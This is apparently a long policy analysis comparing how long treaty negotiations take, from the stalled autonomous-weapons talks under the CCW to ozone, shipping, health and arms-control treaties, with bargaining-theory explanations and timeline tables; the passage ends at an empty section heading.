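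Most of the other governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The Red Cross has made this argument in most detail. A person who launches an autonomous weapon gives it a general description of a target but does not know what it will strike, where or when. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for tanks over a large area for two hours. The commander can judge the risk to civilians at launch, but not whether a bus will be passing when the drone finds a tank. Existing law requires precautions but does not limit how large an area a weapon may search or for how long.

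Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has therefore asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and for limits on the rest. In August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined the UN in calling for binding rules (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). After the conference the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

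The Red Cross has the stronger argument, because a general duty of precaution leaves each army to decide how much control is enough. If existing law already settles the matter, as the United States and Russia maintain, they should have little to lose by writing it down. Under Thursday evening's draft, a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", yet they still would not accept a binding mandate. They presumably want to keep their freedom to interpret the law. An American officer might answer that the United States would follow written limits and its enemies would not, and there is no good reply to that if the treaty has no inspections.

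### Military advantage

Autonomy has become more useful since the talks began. In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop by jamming. Software also reacts faster than people do and lets one person direct many drones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

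In 1995, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them. Few armies thought such lasers would win battles, and the protocol still allowed lasers for range-finding and guidance. Armies would have to give up far more under a ban on autonomous weapons.

Military interest doesn't determine every government's position, though. France, Germany and Italy joined the October call for a strict mandate despite their large arms industries. But the states that resisted a timetable for a binding instrument included three of the leading developers of these weapons, the United States, Russia and Israel.

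### Software that nobody can inspect

Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to fire. The difference may be a few lines of code, which an army could change with an update after an inspection. Inspectors would need to read the targeting software, which armies guard closely because an enemy who understood it could learn to fool it. Investigators who recover the wreckage after an attack may still be unable to tell whether anyone approved the strike. Armies could keep secure records of each decision, but outsiders would have to trust that the records were complete.

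The difficulty of verification has probably caused less of the delay so far. Delegates have spent little time discussing inspections, and the rolling text relied mainly on governments to check their own weapons. The landmine treaty has no inspectorate either. Verification would matter more if the major powers began to negotiate seriously, because each would want to know that the others had not kept an advantage.

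### Blocking by procedure

Russia's dispute over observers in November repeated an earlier tactic. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, so the group spent the week in informal discussion. Short meetings can also prevent debate, even if no one objects. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate.

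The talks lost days or weeks to these episodes, which doesn't explain why they have lasted 13 years. The consensus rule had a far larger effect because it let a few states decide what the group could work on. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, but they last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they revised the protocol on mines.

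### What armies were doing in the meantime

In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had used drones and other weapons in 2020 to hunt down retreating troops. One was the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone that the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone this way, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. The separate expert group that holds the talks on autonomous weapons met for only one week in 2020.

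In October 2023 a Ukrainian company told New Scientist that its Saker Scout drones had begun, on a small scale, to find and attack targets without human help. A few weeks later the parties to the CCW gave the expert group its three-year mandate.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely, but that if a drone lost its signal, AI took over and followed a planned route. The attack therefore fell somewhere between remote control and autonomy, where a rule would be hardest to write. In Geneva, the latest version of the rolling text dated from May, and the next came in September.

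These accounts show that armies moved from disputed cases of autonomy to openly relying on it within about five years, while governments were still discussing whether to negotiate. None of the accounts proves beyond doubt that a machine chose to kill a person.

Fourteen years have passed since Human Rights Watch proposed a ban, and negotiations on a binding treaty have not started. States spent about 16 years without a clear mandate to draft the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even if the parties adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, it will take effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect 33 months after it was adopted. At that pace, an autonomous weapons protocol would take effect in 2031, 11 years after the reported use in Libya, and would bind only the states that joined.

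### The General Assembly or a treaty among willing states

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons will have to seek rules outside the CCW. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, which could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban, and would include more than 60 countries that are not parties to the CCW.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it called for informal consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. In the autumn of 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution asking the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States had voted for the two earlier resolutions but voted against this one. In the latest vote, in October 2026,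 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Supporters can't count on all 163 governments if they try to move the talks out of the CCW. Many governments vote for these resolutions because the resolutions are not binding and leave the negotiating to the CCW. Some would hesitate to negotiate a treaty that the United States and Russia would probably not join.

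Willing states could instead negotiate by themselves, as they did in the Ottawa and Oslo processes. They could probably agree much sooner than the CCW to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest. Their armies would follow common rules, and their arms companies would have to build weapons that comply. But campaigners for the earlier bans could point to survivors and measured failure rates, because landmines and cluster munitions had injured civilians for decades. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record yet, and armies are finding them more useful every year. A country that faces Russian jamming would be reluctant to give up drones that can operate despite it.

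The new mandate may also make it harder to move the talks out of the CCW. When the CCW's parties failed to agree on any mandate for cluster munitions in 2006, Norway soon started talks elsewhere. In 2026 the parties agreed on a weak mandate for autonomous weapons, so a cautious government can now say that it is waiting for the expert group to finish in 2028.

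## Ozone, shipping and health treaties that can be changed without fresh ratification

If states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028, it will bind only those that formally accept it, and each later amendment will normally need their formal acceptance too. Governments have agreed to faster arrangements for refrigerants, ships and epidemics, in which joining the main treaty includes accepting a procedure for changing parts of it. These procedures differ mainly in what happens to a state that dislikes a change.

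### Tighter limits on ozone-damaging chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original protocol only required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators expected the science to change, so they let the parties "adjust" the limits in three steps:

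1. All parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change.
3. The UN notifies the parties, and six months later the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in 1990 and published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, so neither group can outvote the other. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

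The parties agreed in London on 29 June 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000. The change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Under the notice rule, the parties must have received the proposals by late December 1989, so the whole process took at least 14 months. Another set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Two of those months passed before the UN sent the formal notice.

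The parties can adjust limits only on chemicals the protocol already lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting used both procedures. Its amendment, which added the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments.

The Kigali Amendment took much longer. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the protocol in 2009. India, Saudi Arabia and several other countries argued that these gases belonged in the climate treaty and worried about the price of substitutes. The parties did not agree to negotiate an amendment until November 2015. They finished it 11 months later in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It took effect in January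 2019 for the states that had ratified it, which did not yet include the United States, China or India.

By contrast, in September 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs ten years sooner than planned. HCFCs were an earlier group of CFC substitutes that the protocol already listed. Governments had made the proposals only six months before, and the change took effect the following May. But ratification accounted for little more than two of the almost ten years that HFCs took. The parties spent most of that time arguing about whether the ozone treaty should cover HFCs, which an easier ratification rule would not have settled. Now that the Kigali Amendment is in force, its parties can adjust the HFC limits too.

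Governments could accept being bound by a majority vote on ozone partly because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and were developing substitutes. Since 1990 a fund has paid developing countries' costs, and the parties restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A state that loses a vote can also withdraw at a year's notice, though not in its first four years under the limits.

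### Silence as consent in shipping

Governments adopted the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in 1914, after the Titanic sank. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, now administers the convention. Under early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. As IMO points out, an amendment to a popular convention could therefore need more acceptances than the convention had needed to enter into force. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the safety convention six times, but none took effect.

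In 1974 governments wrote a new convention on safety at sea that uses tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the parties voting in an IMO committee or conference can adopt an amendment to most of the technical rules. The parties set a deadline for objections, normally two years away and never less than one. The amendment takes effect six months after the deadline unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects is not bound by the new rule but cannot block it alone. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, this procedure is why governments have been able to update the convention so often.

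Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) changed shipping rules without fresh ratification after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they feared that terrorists might turn to ships. In November 2001 they agreed to draw up security rules. A conference adopted the rules in December 2002, and the deadline for objections passed on 1 January 2004. From July 2004, two years and eight months after members agreed to start, ships and ports needed security officers and approved security plans.

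IMO's own founding treaty still uses the old method, so the two methods can be compared within one organisation. An amendment adopted in November 1993 took effect nine years later, in November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal database. In 2026 i-law still listed an amendment from December 2021 as not in force. Both amendments mainly concern the size of IMO's governing council, so strong opposition is probably not the reason for the delay. Most governments are in no hurry to send such a change to their parliaments, and under tacit acceptance their inaction would count as agreement.

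Tacit acceptance does not help a proposal that cannot win the first vote. In October 2025 IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

### Opting out of health rules

The International Health Regulations require 197 states to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, and to report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's annual Assembly can amend the regulations, and an amendment binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline. Unlike in shipping, rejections cannot block an amendment for the other parties, however many states reject it.

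The latest changes began with an American proposal, which reached all parties on 20 January 2022, according to WHO's *Seventy-fifth World Health Assembly*. That May the Assembly could agree only on a faster timetable for future amendments. States would have 10 months instead of 18 to reject an amendment, and it would take effect after 12 months instead of 24. This change was itself subject to the old rules, so it could not take effect for two years.

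Governments meanwhile submitted more than 300 other amendments by September 2022, according to the Council of the EU. A working group negotiated them from November 2022 to May 2024, and the Assembly adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024, the day after the faster timetable took effect. WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and the amendments became binding exactly a year later. They created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the regulations. The whole process took three years and eight months, including about a year and a half of negotiations in the working group.

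The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a statement published by the US health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments expanded WHO's authority and threatened national sovereignty. They added that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving WHO.

Some of the statement's objections are exaggerated. It says the amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents, but the text also allows paper ones, and WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. The objection to being bound by silence is more serious, because several friendlier governments also had trouble with it. Eleven states rejected the amendments in time. Seven of them, including Canada and Germany, said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw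 their rejections once they had it. Ten months is a short time for a parliament, so the Assembly probably caused some of these rejections by speeding up the timetable.

Even so, the amendments came into force for more than 180 states within 16 months of their adoption, without a single ratification. But the process has caused some confusion. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, for example, nobody can be sure what the declaration means legally for a state that rejected the term.

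### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 20 national leaders called for a pandemic treaty. WHO's members agreed that December to negotiate one, so getting a mandate took nine months, compared with about 16 years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of intensive negotiations (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The United States had left the talks that January. PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the deciding committee vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions.

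The agreement is an ordinary treaty and needs 60 ratifications, according to Think Global Health. So far it has none, because governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex is supposed to set out the central trade, in which a country where a dangerous germ appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

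Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two designs they had to compare in July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay under the control of the countries that supplied them. A manufacturer would have to accept conditions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would build on the laboratories and databases that scientists already use, with more flexible conditions.

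Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier linking each sample to the sequences scientists derive from it. The dispute is mainly about when a company's obligations begin. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow the science and push companies to find ways around the system.

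After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But negotiators had not reached an agreement after nine rounds. Three more are planned for early 2027, before the new deadline in May.

The pandemic sped up the start of negotiations because no government wanted to be seen opposing them, and agreeing to talk required little. If anything, it made the main bargain harder. Rich countries had bought up most of the early vaccines, so poorer countries learned that they needed an enforceable claim rather than a promise. Poorer countries also have the most leverage before they agree to share samples. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Algeria, speaking for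 the African group, as saying that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn trust.

The urgency has also faded. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, reports that a few delegations concluded in September that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". An earlier, similar dispute suggests that agreement is possible but slow. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines, and WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on terms for influenza alone.

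### Six months after Chernobyl

Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the radiation. In mid-May Gorbachev proposed an international warning system. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency drafted a treaty in four weeks that summer, governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October.

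The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others at once if an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border. This was easy to accept because any country might be downwind of the next accident, and the duty is only to share information, not to close reactors or admit inspectors. A state would gain little by hiding a large release, since its neighbours' instruments would detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, which gave the experts a starting point. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect.

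The negotiators also left out the difficult issues. States may choose whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. Even the duty to notify has no enforcement mechanism. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no government ever reported an accident.

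| Rule | First proposal to start of talks | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | Emergency or new technology to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments of 1990 | – | Proposals circulated by December 1989, agreed June 1990: at least 6 months | June 1990 to March 1991: 8 months | – |
| Kigali Amendment | 2009 to November 2015: over 6 years | November 2015 to October 2016: 11 months | October 2016 to January 2019: 2 years 3 months | Wide use of HFCs (early 1990s) to 2019: over 25 years |
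| Ship security rules | – | November 2001 to December 2002: 13 months | December 2002 to July 2004: 19 months | September 2001 to July 2004: 2 years 10 months |
| Health amendments of 2024 | January to November 2022: 10 months | November 2022 to June 2024: 19 months | June 2024 to September 2025: 16 months | Start of the pandemic (early 2020) to 2025: over 5 years |
| Pandemic agreement | March to December 2021: 9 months | December 2021 to May 2025: 3 years 5 months, without the annex | Not in force | Not in force after almost 7 years |
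| Nuclear accident notification | May to July 1986: 2 months | July to September 1986: 2 months | September to October 1986: 1 month | April to October 1986: 6 months |

### Whether the procedures would work for weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, so arms control can use this approach to some extent. But those changes add detail to a ban that the parties have already accepted. Governments seem much less likely to let others set the number of missiles they may have.

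One reason states are less willing to accept binding votes on weapons is that a country that loses a vote on missiles might be unable to defend itself, whereas one that loses a vote on refrigerants has to pay for new equipment. The ozone and shipping treaties give the countries most affected extra weight, through separate majorities and the tonnage rule respectively. A weapons treaty that did the same would have to weight votes by arsenal, and the United States and Russia could then block any change to nuclear limits, as they can now.

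Rivalry makes opting out a problem too. Countries still benefit from following a health amendment that one of them rejects, but if Russia opted out of a new limit on armed drones, Ukraine and its allies would have little reason to accept it. Each government would want to wait to see what its rivals did, and might object just before the deadline to be safe. Negotiators could make the change depend on acceptance by every major military power, but this would give each of them a veto, like the one that has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban out of force.

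States would also need to catch cheating sooner than they did under the ozone treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The treaty had worked, but the violation went unnoticed for about six years. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer recovers over decades. A country that secretly built weapons for six years could gain an advantage its rivals might be unable to reverse, so those rivals would want inspections in place before they let any limit change automatically.

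## Why the negotiations took as long as they did

The table lists the main cases by how long the talks took, with unfinished talks last. A dash means that an interval does not apply or has no clear starting date.

| Case | First proposal to start of talks | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | New technology or emergency to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 6 months |
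| Nuclear weapons ban | About 19 years | 3 months | 3 years 6 months | 75 years, for parties only |
| Moscow Treaty | – | 6 months | 1 year | – |
| Ozone adjustments of 1990 | – | At least 6 months | 8 months | – |
| Arms trade | About 15 years | 9 months | 21 months | – |
| Landmines | 4 years | 11 months | 17 months | Over 50 years |
| New START | – | 11 months | 10 months | – |
| Kigali Amendment | Over 6 years | 11 months | 2 years 3 months | Over 25 years |
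| Ship security rules | – | 13 months | 19 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Cluster munitions | About 33 years | 15 months | 2 years 2 months | 67 years |
| Health amendments of 2024 | 10 months | 19 months | 16 months | Over 5 years |
| Biological weapons | About 1 year | 2 years 5 months | 3 years 3 months | None needed |
| SALT I | 5 years 10 months | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | – |
| Comprehensive test ban | 38 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years | None in force after 69 years |
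| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 7 years | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 9 months | About 25 years |
| Pandemic agreement | 9 months | 3 years 5 months, without the annex | Not in force | Not in force after almost 7 years |
| Partial test ban | 3 years 5 months | 4 years 9 months | 11 weeks | 18 years |
| INF Treaty | – | 6 years | 6 months | – |
| SALT II | – | 6 years 7 months | Never | – |
| Chemical weapons | About 16 years | About 8½ years | 4 years 8 months | None needed for the ban, about 40 years to list Novichoks |
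| START I | – | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | Over 24 years for multiple warheads |
| Biological weapons protocol | 3 years 4 months | Failed after 6 years 6 months | – | – |
| Fissile material | 4 years 8 months | Lapsed after a few weeks in 1998 | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons | Not started after 14 years | – | – | None yet |

For ten finished arms treaties, the table gives both the time from first proposal to the start of talks and the length of the talks. In eight of the ten, getting talks started took longer than the talks themselves. The median wait was about 11 years, and the median length of the talks was about two and a half. First proposals are hard to date, and ten well-known treaties are not a random sample, but the difference is large. A theory that covers only the talks will miss most of the delay.

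The four longest negotiations that produced a text (START I, chemical weapons, SALT II and the INF Treaty) all dealt with weapons that the superpowers already held in large numbers.

### Holding out for better terms

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats a negotiation as a contest of patience. Two states can choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either deal than none. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. When one gives in, they carry out the deal and watch each other for cheating.

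Each side weighs the cost of waiting another year against the value of the better terms multiplied by the chance that the other side concedes in that year. In equilibrium the two amounts are equal, so neither side can do better by changing its plan. It follows that:

expected wait = value of the better terms ÷ the two sides' combined yearly cost of delay

The value of the better terms adds up over every year the treaty lasts, so a longer treaty gives both sides more to hold out for. Suppose the better terms are worth $1 billion a year, each year without a treaty costs each side $2 billion, and both sides discount future money by 5% a year. Under a 5-year treaty, the better terms are worth about $4.4 billion. Delay costs the two sides a combined $4 billion a year, so the expected wait is about 13 months. Under a 50-year treaty, the better terms are worth about $18.4 billion, and the expected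 wait is just over four and a half years.

This example assumes that the two sides will negotiate a successor on new terms when the treaty expires. If they expected cooperation to end then, a late start would only postpone the same benefits, and the length of the treaty would make little difference.

Political scientists had mostly argued that states cooperate more easily when they place a high value on what a deal will bring them in later years (a long "shadow of the future"), because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon agrees that a long shadow helps states keep a deal, but argues that it also makes them bargain harder over the terms. In a second version of the model, neither side knows how much delay hurts the other. Each can hold out to prove that it can tolerate delay, and the side that delay hurts less gets the terms it wants.

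The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when negotiators can offer any compromise in between. In some models they agree immediately, and in others they still wait for years.

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested the prediction in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of international agreements on different subjects. Agreements that had no finite-duration clause (one that ends the agreement on a set date unless it is renewed) and were not short-term in some other way took twice as long to negotiate as the others.

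This doesn't mean that adding such a clause would halve a negotiation, because negotiators may include one mostly for routine matters that they would have settled quickly anyway. A sample of finished agreements also leaves out every negotiation that failed.

Arms treaties give only weak support to the idea that longer-lasting agreements take longer to negotiate. SALT II, which was due to expire at the end of 1985, took longer to negotiate than the INF Treaty, which had no end date. The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also have no end date, and negotiators finished each in 15 months or less. In May 1972, after 30 months of talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles and a permanent treaty on missile defence on the same day.

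Fearon's model can explain the quick bans, because the wait also depends on how much more each side gains from the deal it prefers than from the one its opponent prefers. All the parties to the landmine treaty accepted the same duty, so they had less to fight over than two superpowers negotiating how many missiles each could keep. But if this explains the quick bans, the yearly value of the terms matters more than how many years they last, and an end date will do little to speed up talks between rivals who care a great deal about the terms.

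### What a veto adds

In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2020) study holding out when any number of parties must divide a fixed benefit. Before each session, any party can publicly commit to rejecting less than a certain share, as a government does when it promises voters that it will never accept some clause. Some of these commitments fail, for example because new evidence gives the government an excuse to back down. A party chosen at random then proposes a division. If too few of the others accept, everyone waits for the next session.

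When agreement must be unanimous, the other parties cannot leave a stubborn one out. Each party therefore has a reason to commit to demanding nearly everything and hope that the others' commitments fail. In the worst case, the parties agree only in a session where at most one commitment holds.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024), a later version of the same work, gives a formula for how often that happens. If each commitment fails half the time, three parties need two sessions on average, five need about five, and ten need about 93. The parties can avoid delay if commitments are reliable enough, because each then has little to gain by betting that the others' commitments will fail. But the reliability they need rises with the number of parties.

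Miettinen and Vanberg find that the delay disappears under every rule short of unanimity, including one that requires the consent of all but one party. Under such rules, whoever makes the proposal will leave out the party that demands the most, so the parties lower their demands to be included.

Their model also suggests that long gaps between sessions make the problem worse. When sessions follow each other very quickly, an outcome without delay is always possible, though not guaranteed. Miettinen and Vanberg warn that this result depends on parties being able to renew their commitments before every session, however soon it comes. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more meetings would help the experts on autonomous weapons.

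In the model, the parties left out of a deal have to live with it, but a state that loses a vote on a disarmament treaty can refuse to join.

In 2002, the economists Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo came to the opposite conclusion about voting rules. They assumed that the benefit on offer changes over time, so waiting can be worthwhile. Under majority rule, the parties may settle too early because each fears being left out of a later deal. Under unanimity, no party can be left out, so they wait as long as it is worthwhile.

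In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) found support for this in a laboratory experiment. According to an earlier version of the paper, though, groups using majority rule also delayed more than the theory predicts.

Both models can be right, because they make different assumptions about what the parties gain by waiting. The parties to the test-ban talks did gain from waiting, because seismologists were getting better at telling explosions from earthquakes. It is harder to see what the Conference on Disarmament has gained from almost three decades without talks on fissile material.

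#### How often 128 states would agree by chance

Suppose that each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a decision. If one objection were enough to block it, the decision would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). If two objections were needed, it would pass about 63% of the time.

In practice, the same few governments keep objecting, and their reasons don't change much from one meeting to the next. The parties have talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. If they had a 28% chance of success each year, the odds of failing for that long would be about 1.5%. Adding a hundred small states to a forum might hardly affect the odds of agreement, while adding one major military power could affect them a lot. Objections also aren't independent, because, as Ebo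 and Prizeman noted, one delegation may speak for several.

The number of parties seems to matter somewhat. Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. But START I took nine years with only two parties, and dozens of governments wrote the nuclear accident convention in two months.

The effect of the veto is clearest before talks begin, as in the long waits for a mandate to negotiate on chemical and autonomous weapons. The states that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions got their treaties soon after they stopped waiting for every state to agree.

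Fearon's model helps explain why that worked. Holding out is less attractive in talks among many parties, because the others may make a deal without the state that holds out. When European governments were negotiating the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. The threat is weaker when the others need the state that is holding out, as they do when it owns the weapons.

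### Inspections that reveal too much

Two states in an arms race could save money by agreeing on limits, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides would always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

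Inspectors also see things unrelated to cheating. Under a workable deal, the inspected state therefore has to reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or to build better weapons. Suppose inspectors need 20 visits a year to find a hidden programme, but would learn after 10 where the host's air defences are weak. No number of visits would then satisfy both sides, however long they negotiated.

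Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these. American officials took this as a sign that it still had weapons, when it had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.
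- **The years between the world wars.** The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because a country could quickly call up trained men or convert civilian aircraft. Britain opposed the inspections that such limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material had become.
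- **The Cold War.** An American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of strategic missiles failed, while SALT I succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. But the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles by then, which could explain the change equally well.

The INF talks are the best evidence that the trade-off can lengthen a negotiation that eventually succeeds. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. After 1985 its negotiators designed narrower inspections. One idea was to place a sensor outside a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Arguments over inspections delayed the treaty even after the two sides had agreed on the limits. But they explain only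 part of the six years the negotiations took, which also included the Soviet walkout.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies make the problem worst. They sort 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, they will see more unrelated secrets.

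| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states had many ways to check limits | Warships and aircraft: states accepted only limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

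Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". They do not claim that technology alone determines whether states agree, and their categories are more useful for explaining which agreements exist than how long those agreements took to negotiate. States can also decide to do without inspections, as they did for biological weapons.

Fearon thinks that disputes over terms held up American and Soviet arms control more than monitoring did. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American arms, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. American officials doubted that they could verify a treaty, but many also thought that their country was better off building more weapons. By the time of SALT I, satellites had solved most of the monitoring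 problem, but the two sides still spent 30 months arguing, mostly about terms.

Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that expects to win an arms race should prefer to get the same advantage through a treaty, at less cost. That holds only if its rival is willing to concede that advantage in advance. In 1955 the Soviet Union was not willing to, so even with perfect monitoring the two sides would have had the dispute over terms that Fearon describes.

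The historical record probably understates the importance of monitoring. As Fearon points out, states have little reason to negotiate seriously over weapons they cannot monitor. Anyone who studies only the talks that took place will therefore find mostly arguments about terms.

Monitoring seems to have affected which weapons states were willing to negotiate over more than how long the negotiations took. Their length seems to have depended more on the terms of the treaty. The comprehensive test ban, with its worldwide monitoring system, took no longer to draft than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. START I is a partial exception, because its negotiators spent much of the last stage on counting rules and verification details.

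### Changes of government

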